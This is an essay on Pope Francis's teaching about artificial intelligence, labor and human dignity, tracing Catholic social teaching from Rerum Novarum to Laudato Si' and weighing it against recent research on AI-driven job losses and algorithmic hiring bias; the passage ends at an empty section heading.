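# Pope Francis on artificial intelligence, work and the dignity of labor

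## Catholic teaching on work, and where Francis spoke about AI

Pope Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in 2025, held that work is part of a full human life and that technical progress should not aim at replacing it. Francis (2015) made this argument about machines in general in *Laudato Si’*, his letter on the environment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) addressed AI itself, adding that respect for human dignity forbids equating a person with a set of data. He proposed remedies including retraining, regulation and a regular cash payment for everyone.

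Francis drew on Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and church documents on economic and political life usually dated from 1891. The weightiest are encyclicals, formal teaching letters from a pope, which carry more authority than a speech or an annual message. Most of what Francis believed about work comes from two earlier encyclicals. Both deal with industrial change, one in the age of the factory and the other in the age of the microprocessor.

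### Wages and unions in the industrial revolution

In 1891 Leo XIII addressed the misery of the industrial working class in *Rerum Novarum*. The old craft guilds had disappeared in the previous century and nothing had replaced them, so workers faced their employers and unchecked competition alone. He wrote that a few very rich men had laid on the poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself".

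Socialists wanted to solve this by abolishing private property, but Leo XIII thought that would hurt workers first. In his view, a laborer who saves his wages and buys a plot of land still holds those wages in another form. If the land becomes common property, he loses the freedom to use his pay as he likes and the hope of bettering his condition. Leo XIII therefore defended private ownership but placed duties on owners, beginning with the duty not to use workers as things.

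Leo XIII's argument about wages is the part of his encyclical *Rerum Novarum* that lasted. He argued that a wage can be unjust even if both sides agreed to it, whereas defenders of free contract held that an employer who pays what he promised owes nothing more. Leo reasoned that labor is both personal and necessary. If it were only personal, a worker could sell his strength at any price or give it away, because it belongs to him. But staying alive is a duty, and the poor can stay alive only by what they earn. Natural justice therefore requires every contract to pay at least enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner". A worker who takes less out of need or fear is a victim of force, even if he agreed to it. The doctrine was centuries old, but according to Ryan (1911), in *Rerum Novarum*, an article for the Catholic Encyclopedia, nobody had stated it with such precision and authority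 before.

Leo XIII looked first to associations, especially unions, to secure fair terms for workers. He argued that people have a natural right to form unions because the same impulse leads them to form political societies, so a state that forbids unions contradicts the principle of its own existence. But he suspected that secret leaders ran many existing unions, and he urged Catholics to found their own. He thought the law could intervene only when nothing else would remedy a harm, and only as far as necessary. He wanted shorter hours for miners, rest on Sundays, and no factory work for children until their bodies and minds were sufficiently developed.

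Machines hardly appear in this teaching. Leo XIII was arguing about the terms of employment and took employment itself for granted. He thought the classes could live in harmony because each needed the other: "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". Automation calls the first half of that claim into question. If owners can do without workers, the right to a living wage remains, but fewer people have a wage to which it applies.

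### John Paul II on the worker and the machine

Ninety years later John Paul II (1981), in *Laborem Exercens*, named automation first among the changes he expected to reshape work, and thought it might leave millions of skilled workers unemployed for a time or in need of retraining. Earlier encyclicals had mostly meant industrial labor, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Laborem Exercens*, but John Paul II included intellectual work, nursing, and the labor of women who run homes and bring up children. Animals do not work in his sense of the word, and strictly speaking neither do machines, since he put the verb in quotation marks when a machine was its subject.

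John Paul II relied mainly on a distinction between two senses of work. Work in the objective sense is what people do and what they do it with: farming, manufacturing, services, research, and the tools and technology they use. Work in the subjective sense is the same activity seen as the act of a person, who is free, plans, and makes decisions about his or her own life. John Paul II accepted that a surgeon's work and a hospital cleaner's work differ in objective value. In the subjective sense the two workers are equal, because the value of work comes first from the fact that a person is doing it. He contrasted the ancient world's view that manual labor was unworthy of free men and should be left to slaves with the years Jesus spent working as a carpenter. He concluded that work is "for man" and not man "for work".

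From this John Paul II concluded that labor has priority over capital, by which he meant natural resources and all the means of production. He reasoned that every tool, from the simplest implement to the factory and the computer, is the product of earlier work, and that in any act of production the person is the cause and the equipment is the instrument. An economy that treats workers as one more input reverses this order, and he was willing to call that reversal "capitalism" wherever it occurred, whatever its defenders called it. He looked more favorably on schemes that give workers shares, part of the profits or a say in management than on state ownership, since officials can monopolize control just as private owners can.

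John Paul II called technology an ally because it makes work easier, faster and more productive. But he wrote that for the worker it can become "almost his enemy" when mechanization strips a job of satisfaction, creativity and responsibility, when it takes the job away altogether, or when people exalt the machine so far that the worker becomes its slave. Only the loss of the job is displacement in the ordinary sense. The other two harms fall on people who are still employed, and Francis also worried about those two harms.

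This teaching does not settle when an employer may buy labor-saving machinery. Equipment that does a warehouse's heavy lifting is, by John Paul II's account, an ally if the lifters move to better jobs in the same building, but something closer to an enemy if they are laid off. The priority of labor ranks persons above things, but it does not establish how many layoffs a given gain in safety or output could justify. John Paul II did not try to settle that question because he thought scientific analysis of such changes was not the Church's job. He was firmer about unemployment, which he called an evil in all cases. He gave responsibility for fighting it to the "indirect employer", his term for the state and every other body that shapes the terms on which the actual employer hires.

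### From "subdue the earth" to the technocratic paradigm

When Francis discussed work in *Laudato Si’*, he cited John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* and kept its central religious idea. John Paul II taught that people who work share in the Creator's activity and carry it further, and should therefore also rest, as God did. Francis wrote that people who develop the world prudently become the instrument God uses to bring out the potential in things. The work need not be manual, and his examples include producing a social report and designing a new technology. Still, he was particularly fond of manual work. Francis (2024), in *Audience with Delegations from Confartigianato*, told Italian artisans that it made them participants in God's creative work, and added that machines replicate while people invent. That claim about what machines can do has aged badly, but the religious point does not depend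 on it.

The two popes started from different biblical verses, though. John Paul II built his account on God's command to "subdue the earth", and therefore on human dominion. Francis started from the later verse in which God places man and woman in a garden to till it and keep it. He complained that Christians had often taught mastery over nature when they should have taught stewardship, which sometimes requires a worker to leave things alone.

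The same distrust of mastery lies behind Francis's criticism of the technocratic paradigm, his name for the habit of treating efficiency and technical control as the measure of everything. He described a person who confronts the world as formless material and gradually gains control of it through rational procedure. He praised medicine and engineering, and even the beauty of skyscrapers, but he objected to people taking the aims and method of technology as a model for the whole of life, until other human beings also look like material. In business, he thought, this habit leads people to accept each technical advance for the sake of profit without asking what it might do to anyone. John Paul II had already condemned "economism", the error of considering labor only for its economic purpose. Francis extended that criticism from labor to nature, politics and knowledge.

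AI worried Francis partly because it seemed to fit the paradigm so well. In *An exciting and fearsome tool*, his address to the G7 group of large economies, Francis (2024) argued that AI can examine only what people have expressed in numbers, and that those who rely on it may come to overlook everything else.

The technocratic paradigm is a very broad diagnosis, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Francis allowed that people sometimes escape it, as when cooperatives of small producers choose cleaner methods, but he offered no test for when an ordinary purchase of software belongs to it. The idea is most useful when applied to a specific decision, such as laying off workers and installing machines to cut costs, an example Francis himself gave.

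### Two senses of dignity

Francis used "dignity" to mean two things, often without saying which he meant. Intrinsic dignity is the worth every person has by being human, which no one can earn or lose. The dignity of work is the worth that work has because a person does it, together with the standing and self-respect a person gains by working. People often lose that standing when they lose a job.

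In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Francis (2023) asked a yearly gathering of technologists, executives and church officials to make intrinsic human dignity their key criterion for judging new technologies. He told them that data alone cannot measure a person's fundamental value. He also retold the story of the Tower of Babel, in which the builders valued workers only for their use to the project. Bricks took so much labor to make that people cried out when one fell, but nobody said anything when a worker fell.

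The main source on the dignity of work is again John Paul II, who wrote that work expresses a person's dignity and increases it, so that the worker becomes in a sense "more a human being". His passage on disabled people shows that he did not think someone without work is less of a human being, as that line alone might suggest. He wrote that disabled people have innate and inviolable rights whatever they can or cannot do, and that their dignity as persons is the reason the community must offer them work suited to their abilities.

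Francis's two fears about AI concern different senses of dignity. A worker displaced by a machine keeps their intrinsic dignity but loses pay, standing and a place to grow. An employer who treats a worker as a score computed from past behavior fails to respect that worker's intrinsic dignity, even if the worker keeps both job and salary. A monthly payment from the government would help the displaced worker to eat, but it would not stop an employer from treating a worker as a score.

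### The texts and their occasions

Francis never wrote an encyclical on AI. His remarks on AI and work are spread across a decade of documents of unequal weight, and the best-known ones often contain the least about jobs. The G7 address is the clearest example. Francis read only part of it aloud because of time limits, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, a report on the US Catholic bishops' website, but the full text went into the official record. That text contains only two passing references to work, one of which counts handing arduous tasks to machines as a benefit.

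Eight days later he said slightly more to the Centesimus Annus foundation, a Vatican nonprofit that promotes church teaching on finance and economics, according to Sunday Examiner's *AI* (2024). In *Audience with participants in the International Conference*, Francis (2024) listed the job market among seven topics for study.

In his speeches to workers, Francis tended to focus on labor rather than AI. He spoke about labor at length in Genoa in 2017. At his audience with artisans in February 2024, he talked about machines and technologies but never mentioned AI by name. Chicago Catholic's *Pope asks artisans to show real value of things and people* (2024) puts attendance at about 7,000. He also spoke repeatedly to the popular movements, grassroots organizations of poor and informal workers.

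Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued the note *Antiqua et Nova* in Francis's last months. It is in the table, though Francis did not write it. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his successor Leo XIV referred readers to four existing church treatments of AI: that note, the peace message, the G7 address and a message on communications. None of the four is mainly about work.

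| Date | Text | Kind of document and audience | How much about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2015 | *Laudato Si’* | Encyclical, to everyone | Six paragraphs on employment; machines, not AI |
| 27 May 2017 | Genoa speech | Speech to representatives of the world of labor | Work throughout |
| October 2021 | Message to popular movements | Video message to organizations of poor and informal workers | Substantial: basic income and shorter hours |
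| 27 March 2023 | Minerva Dialogues | Speech to technologists and church officials | The Babel story only; nothing on job losses |
| 8 December 2023, for 1 January 2024 | World Day of Peace message | Annual message to governments, religious leaders and the public | One paragraph on the workplace; a mention of AI judging job applicants |
| 24 January 2024 | World Day of Social Communications message | Annual message on the media, to the public | Very little |
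| 10 February 2024 | Confartigianato | Speech to Italian artisans and small businesses | Work throughout; never names AI |
| 14 June 2024 | G7 address | Speech to heads of government | Two passing mentions |
| 22 June 2024 | Centesimus Annus foundation | Speech to scholars and business experts | One point of seven: job losses and retraining |
| September 2024 | Speech to popular movements | Speech to organizations of poor and informal workers | Some: basic income, with AI as one reason |
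| 14 January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Note from two Vatican departments, on AI in general | One section among many |

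## Machines that replace workers

### The argument in *Laudato Si’*

Francis made his case against replacing workers in six paragraphs of *Laudato Si’*, under the heading "The need to protect employment". He began with what work does for the worker. Early monks had left the cities to seek God in the desert, but Saint Benedict later had his monks live together and combine prayer and reading with manual labor. Francis called finding spiritual meaning in such labor revolutionary. He thought all work should let people use their creativity, plan for the future, develop their talents and deal with others. He concluded that steady employment for everyone should remain a priority, regardless of the "limited interests of business and dubious economic reasoning".

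Francis then wrote that "we were created with a vocation to work" and that the goal should not be that "technological progress increasingly replace human work", because this would harm humanity. He described work as a necessity, part of the meaning of life and a path to growth, so losing it means losing more than income. He also argued that when firms cut production costs by replacing workers with machines, the layoffs hurt the economy by eroding social capital, the trust, dependability and respect for rules that people need in order to live together. He called it "bad business for society" to stop investing in people for the sake of a quick profit.

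Economists would recognize the point about social capital as an argument about externalities, the harms that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. A firm that replaces workers with machines keeps the savings even though the decision harms the town. The size of that harm depends on what happens to the workers afterwards, which researchers can measure. The point about personal growth is harder to test but applies more widely, because it would hold even in a society so rich that nobody needed a wage.

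Francis's argument is weakest where it moves from work in general to paid employment. Someone who loses a job can still raise children or tend a garden, and John Paul II had counted unpaid work at home as work. Many paid jobs also offer little creativity or planning. Francis wrote that work *should* be a setting for growth, which is as much a reason to improve bad jobs as to keep them. His move from work to employment is easier to defend as a claim about the present economy, in which most adults can support themselves only through a paid job.

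To keep jobs available, Francis wanted an economy with many kinds of producers. In farming, for example, he wrote that small producers feed most of the world's people, but economies of scale force them to sell their land or abandon their traditional crops. He said governments have the right and the duty to support these producers, and sometimes to restrain those with more money and power, but in these paragraphs he did not ask governments to ban machines. He also called business a "noble vocation", especially when its owners see creating jobs as part of their service to society.

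### What Francis added about AI

Eight years later, Francis devoted one paragraph of his World Day of Peace message to the workplace. He wrote that industrial uses of AI were rapidly taking over jobs that only people had once done. He feared a "disproportionate benefit for the few" alongside the "impoverishment of many". He asked the international community to give high priority to workers' dignity, employment, job security and just wages.

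He cited no figures and named no industry or country. In the United States, at least, the evidence did not support "rapidly". At almost the same time, from December 2023 to February 2024, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, 94.6% reported no change, 2.8% an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Only about 5% of firms were using AI.

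Francis said even less about jobs to the G7. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), the Vatican's full text of the address, he listed the "world of work" among the fields where people use AI, along with medicine, culture, communications, education and politics. He counted giving "demanding and arduous work to machines" as a benefit, along with wider access to knowledge and faster scientific research. He also warned of greater injustice between advanced and developing nations, or between "dominant and oppressed social classes". That warning could cover displaced workers, but he did not mention them or ask the leaders to protect anyone's job. He asked them to ban autonomous weapons and to keep humans in control of what AI systems choose, since he reserved real decisions for people.

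Francis told the Italian artisans that technology had expanded what their trades could do but should not end up replacing the human imagination. He also described unemployment as a human situation in need of healing. But he was addressing small employers, some of whom could not find qualified staff, and he urged them to hire young people, women and migrants.

Francis set a more specific condition for the news business in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for the 2024 World Day of Social Communications. He welcomed AI provided that it supports journalism on the ground and does not eliminate it. He was thinking of war reporters, some of whom had died so that others could see what they saw. He wrote that people can grasp how absurd wars are only through direct contact with the suffering of civilians. Unlike the argument in *Laudato Si’*, this one rests on what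 the public would lose, and it would still hold if every reporter found an equally fulfilling job elsewhere.

Francis welcomed relief from drudgery, which he listed among AI's promises in the peace message, but he rejected the goal of replacing human work. He did not claim that every existing job must survive or forecast mass unemployment. Leo XIV kept both views in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he called relief from arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks desirable but wrote that protecting employment "must remain the general rule".

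The same machine often helps workers and replaces some of them. Software that answers routine billing questions spares call center agents their dullest calls, and once it answers enough of them, the company needs fewer agents. Francis distinguished between the aim of helping workers and the aim of replacing them, but an employer can easily have both, and he did not explain in his writings how to judge that employer.

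### Do machines only replicate?

Francis had told the artisans that machines replicate while people invent. He expanded on this four months later at the G7, saying that generative AI searches large stores of data and repeats what it finds in an appealing form, but "does not develop new analyses or concepts". He worried about students who use it to write their papers.

This account of the mechanism was wrong even in 2024. A language model composes text from statistical patterns learned in training, and it can produce sentences and programs nobody has written before. It does not ordinarily look up passages and restyle them. Francis's claim is easier to defend if he meant that the results were mostly conventional.

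Even that case has weakened, at least for analytical work. By 2026 economists were testing AI on their own research. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The council advises the president on new policies and data, so his estimate makes sense only if AI can do more than repeat old conclusions.

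A defender of Francis could answer that inventing involves more than producing something new: an artisan intends to make a chair and cares how it turns out, and perhaps no machine does either. If so, the difference lies in the maker's inner life. Customers cannot see it in the finished chair, and an employer comparing costs has no reason to consider it.

The failure of this premise weakens Francis's reassurance to the artisans much more than it weakens his argument against replacement. In *Laudato Si’* he based that argument on what work does for the worker, not on what machines cannot do. If machines can invent, employers can replace more kinds of workers, and his argument applies to more people than he supposed.

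### Are jobs being lost?

The best evidence of lost jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. It tracks employment by age group in occupations more and less exposed to AI, roughly those where AI can do more or less of the work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

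The 19% figure is the gap in employment between the more and less exposed groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If each group starts with 100 jobs and the less exposed group grows to 110, a 19% gap puts the more exposed group at about 89. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more departures. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks. Employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to complement their own work.

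It is unclear how much of this gap is due to AI. The gap remained when the three economists left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and rising interest rates. In the 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a few struggling companies probably do not explain it. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI arrived, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP sample. The economists call their results early and descriptive, and they found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy.

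Studies of other data support the finding about hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster than before. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

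Francis described a firm that lays off its workers and brings in machines, whereas the people typically harmed in these studies are beginners whom nobody hired. A rule against layoffs would not have helped them. Still, if work is a path to growth, as he believed, people who cannot get a first job miss the start of that growth.

Other economists have not found that AI is raising unemployment among recent college graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly US household survey up to August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. It compares each summer with earlier summers because unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher from June to August. The group's unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative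 to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching.

Both results can be right. A graduate who hoped to write software and ends up managing a shop counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the software payroll. In that case AI has kept the graduate out of a better job without causing unemployment. The survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

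Surveys of employers suggest even less disruption. When the Census Bureau repeated its question between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported no change in employment from AI, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, summarizes an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI but executives reported a net effect on employment close to zero over three years. More than 40% of the firms, however, expected future gains or losses. Net figures like these can hide changes in who gets hired, since a company that hires three more engineers and three fewer trainees would report no change.

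Layoff announcements are not much better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and the following January while it pushed into AI, but the company said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy. By November there were signs of an effect beyond technology firms. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, describes what appears to be an internal Goldman Sachs report, in which unemployment rises with exposure to AI in fields such as finance, telecommunications and administration. That evidence is American too, and other weaknesses in the economy since the pandemic may account for part of the pattern.

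The peace message was also about wages, on which the studies disagree. The ADP researchers found that employers were adjusting the number of workers, not base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask the AI system Claude to do. In the occupations with the most AI use, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% among service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. If that result holds up, it is the closest so far to the "disproportionate benefit for the few" that Francis feared. However, it comes from a single paper by an investment firm, and the data end before most of 2026's advances.

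Call centers are the clearest case outside the United States. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global employment in them 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the other 62 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it. But operators plainly want to cut costs, much as Francis described in 2015. TP, one of the largest, is seeking €150 to 170 million in annual savings from AI and other cost-cutting.

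The Philippine outsourcing industry, however, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry includes much besides call centers, so it can grow while call centers shrink worldwide. Even there, finding enough entry-level openings is difficult.

On this evidence, "rapidly" was too strong for the economy as a whole, and still is at the end of 2026. It fits beginners in a few occupations much better. The "impoverishment of many" has not happened, although Edlich and Slok's figures on low-paid workers are a reason to keep checking.

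### Who gains and who loses

Many economists would object that Francis considered only the jobs technology destroys and not the ones it creates. Suppose AI halves the labor a company needs to answer a customer's question, and the price of an answer falls. If customers then ask three times as many questions, the company needs 50% more workers. If they ask only one and a half times as many, it needs 25% fewer. Economists call the first outcome the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

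Some evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) reported in an article on offshore call centers that an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. In the same article, Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that today's AI may similarly be making it easier to trade labor across borders. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes the same argument about demand, and adds that people may keep jobs AI could do because customers want a human or because an institution needs someone to hold accountable. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, though nobody can say in advance how much demand will grow in a given trade. Eight quarters of decline in call centers suggest that it has not grown enough there.

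Even where total employment grows, the workers who had to change jobs may end up worse off. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, better-paid office work is still expanding. But only 10.8% of the call center workers who change jobs move into software, data, customer success or technical support, where the median worker earns between 7% and 13% more. Half move into sales, clerical work or another customer service role, and they usually take a pay cut.

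Francis would have taken the side of those workers, because he judged an economy by whether everyone had access to steady work. But by his reasoning, the people who get the new jobs have a vocation to work too, and an employer who refused the technology to protect the old jobs might never have created theirs. His argument is therefore a better reason to help the workers who lose out than to refuse the machine, and most of what he proposed, including retraining and a basic income, was help of that kind.

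## Workers judged and managed by algorithms

Francis also feared that employers and officials would let software judge people by their records. He raised this concern in short passages in four texts, where he wrote about people in general and mentioned hiring only once, in a list of examples.

### A person and a set of data

Francis urged the technologists at the Minerva Dialogues to be cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms that process data on a person's "makeup and prior behaviour". He said that people often collect such data surreptitiously and that it can carry the prejudices of the society it comes from. He also objected to using a person's past behavior to deny them the chance to change, grow and contribute to society, an objection that would apply even if the data were collected openly and free of prejudice. He feared that algorithms would leave no room for mercy and forgiveness,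 or for the hope that people can change.

In the same speech he criticized a false idea of meritocracy, in which the rich regard their advantages as earned and blame the poor for their poverty. He did not apply this criticism directly to algorithms, but it fits them well. A score based on schools, job titles and unbroken employment partly measures where people started in life, and an employer can easily mistake it for merit.

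In the World Day of Peace message, Francis wrote that AI systems might one day determine whether a mortgage applicant is reliable, whether someone is suitable for a job, whether a convict will offend again, and who should receive asylum or social assistance. Because these systems remove the layers of people who used to handle such cases, he expected errors to multiply, harming individuals first and then, through a "domino effect", creating real social inequality. He also discussed surveillance and social credit systems, which rank citizens, and wrote that respect for human dignity means refusing to let a person's uniqueness be "identified with a set of data".

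The important word there is "identified". Francis objected to treating data about applicants as if it were the whole person, not to the ordinary use of data such as the facts in a CV. Part of his reasoning does not depend on religion. He argued that algorithms give statistical approximations and that some part of reality always escapes measurement. In his message for the World Day of Social Communications, he warned more broadly of "abstract calculations that reduce individuals to data" and deny the uniqueness of each person's story, though he was writing about media and culture rather than personnel departments.

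### Choosing and deciding

In his G7 address, Francis distinguished a machine's choice from a human decision. A machine chooses among possibilities by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can also decide, which in his account takes practical evaluation and the kind of wisdom that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. He therefore asked the G7 leaders to keep people in control, saying that human dignity itself depends on it.

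Francis's example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using the type of offense, behavior in prison and a psychological assessment. It may also draw on ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and even an unpaid parking fine from years earlier can affect the prediction. Francis worried that judges would in practice let the software decide. He said that human beings are always developing and are "capable of surprising us", and that a machine cannot take this into account.

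That last claim is too strong. Software can estimate how often people with similar records stay out of trouble, and programmers can update the estimate as the record changes. Neither the software nor a judge can tell which individual will defy the estimate, but a judge can take a chance on someone, knowing the odds, and answer for it afterwards. Francis's distinction makes most sense as a claim about responsibility, and it would still hold if the software predicted better than the judge.

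### *Antiqua et Nova* on managed workers

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) applies this teaching to work most fully. The Vatican's department for doctrine, headed by Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, wrote it with the department for culture and education, headed by Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça. Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. It quotes him often, but the passage on managing workers is the departments' own.

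The departments granted that AI can raise productivity, create jobs and give workers more innovative tasks. But they wrote that it frequently forces workers to adapt to "the speed and demands of machines", when designers should fit machines to workers. It can also deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. Workers who must constantly keep up lose their sense of agency and the capacity for innovation that employers expect of them. The departments concluded that AI should assist human judgment and must never reduce workers to "cogs in a machine".

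John Paul II worried about machines that strip a job of creativity and responsibility. Surveillance adds another problem, because the data it collects can omit the reason for a worker's actions. Suppose warehouse software records every pause in a packer's work. A manager who looks only at the log will see four lost minutes but not know that the packer was helping an injured colleague.

Some workers may still prefer the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites earlier research in which employees thought performance evaluation by AI was fairer and more accurate than evaluation by the average human manager. That research measured how fair the systems seemed to employees, not how fair they were. The paper also describes a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with help from high-quality AI. The researcher called this "falling asleep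 at the wheel". It suggests that good software can weaken a skilled person's attention, which is close to what the Vatican departments feared.

### An illustration: the gap in the CV

In an invented example, a bookkeeper leaves work for two years to care for her father and then applies for a job. The employer's software, trained on the company's past hiring, scores each applicant out of 100 and forwards only applications that score above 70 for a person to read. Her experience would have earned her 76, but the software deducts ten points for the gap, so nobody reads her application.

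The software learns bias from the company's past hiring. If recruiters used to pass over people with gaps in their work history, the software will too. Because women more often leave work to care for relatives, it will mark down more women than men, even if it has no information about anyone's sex.

None of the companies involved takes responsibility for the decision. The recruiter never saw the bookkeeper's application, the employer trusted the vendor's scores, and the vendor points out that the employer chose the cutoff of 70. This leaves her with nobody to ask for an explanation. Francis warned in the peace message that AI could conceal responsibility for decisions in this way.

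The software's treatment of the gap does not allow for change. Her father may have died, and she may have renewed her qualifications since, but the software still deducts ten points for the two years on her record. A recruiter who phoned her could learn within a minute that the reason for the gap no longer exists.

It is not clear how often real hiring tools penalize career gaps. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* describes 2023 research suggesting that maternity gaps could lead language models to screen out qualified people. Moone (2026), in *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*, reports a similar finding about career gaps in general from a student project at the University of Illinois. By contrast, *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job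 as others, and all ten leaned towards agreeing. But a model can agree with that statement and still give a lower score to a CV with a gap.

*BiasLab* also notes that no known published study directly establishes whether the statement is true. The ten points might reflect prejudice or be accurate on average. Francis's argument about change matters most if they are accurate, because the complaint about bias is then much weaker.

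### Biased recruiters and consistent software

One objection is that a score at least applies the same standard to everyone, while human recruiters are biased too. Experiments certainly support the point about recruiters. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

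Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models, using pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favored women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

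This supports the objection, because developers seem to have removed in a few years a bias that employers have not removed in decades. But favoring Black names is also unequal treatment, and the test did not cover age or career gaps.

AI can also help employers find better candidates. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments in which software interviewed applicants and wrote a report for recruiters. Applicants shortlisted using these reports passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés alone. The final interviewers did not know how anyone had made the shortlist. The estimates are imprecise, and two of the four researchers are affiliated with the recruiting company micro1. The reports improved predictions most for junior applicants, whose résumés contain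 the least information. An interview also gives applicants a chance to explain themselves, which Francis should have welcomed.

The claim about consistency is weaker. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates, wrote each one's résumé in five ways without changing the qualifications, and checked whether six models still ranked each pair of candidates in the same order. Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons changed. The best model preferred the stronger candidate 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its comparisons changed. All six models were small and fairly old. Chen and Xiao did not test human recruiters, who might do no better, but a score that depends on how a résumé is presented does not apply the same standard to everyone.

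Consistency can also do harm when it extends across many employers. Suppose an applicant has an even chance with each of ten employers who judge independently. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in a thousand. If all ten use software that gives each of them the same answer, the chance is one in two.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten models a vacancy and two candidates, asked which one to call back, and varied one candidate's race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs and more likely to agree with each other. The share of candidates whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and after post-training it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic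 groups. Age explained most of that difference, because after post-training the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants.

The simulation used mid-sized models and no human recruiters, so the real figures could be quite different. But the mechanism is the "domino effect" described in the peace message. Human prejudice varies a great deal from firm to firm, so an applicant who is unfairly rejected by one employer can try another. Trying another is less likely to help when employers use the same software.

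A Stanford-led study found evidence of the same pattern in a hiring tool that employers actually used, Fortune (2026) reported. The tool, made by Pymetrics, screens applicants through online games that measure traits such as risk tolerance and altruism. Pymetrics had pooled all its results and found no legally significant disparity. The researchers analyzed 1,746 positions separately, because a tool that favors one group for some jobs and another group for others can look fair overall. They found that the tool recommended Black and Asian applicants less often than the most favored group. If the rates had been equal, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced, according to The American Bazaar's *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (2026). The study covered 4 million applications and found that the same people were rejected repeatedly across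 employers, according to Allwork.Space's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools May Be Rejecting The Same Candidates* (2026).

### Does a human in charge help?

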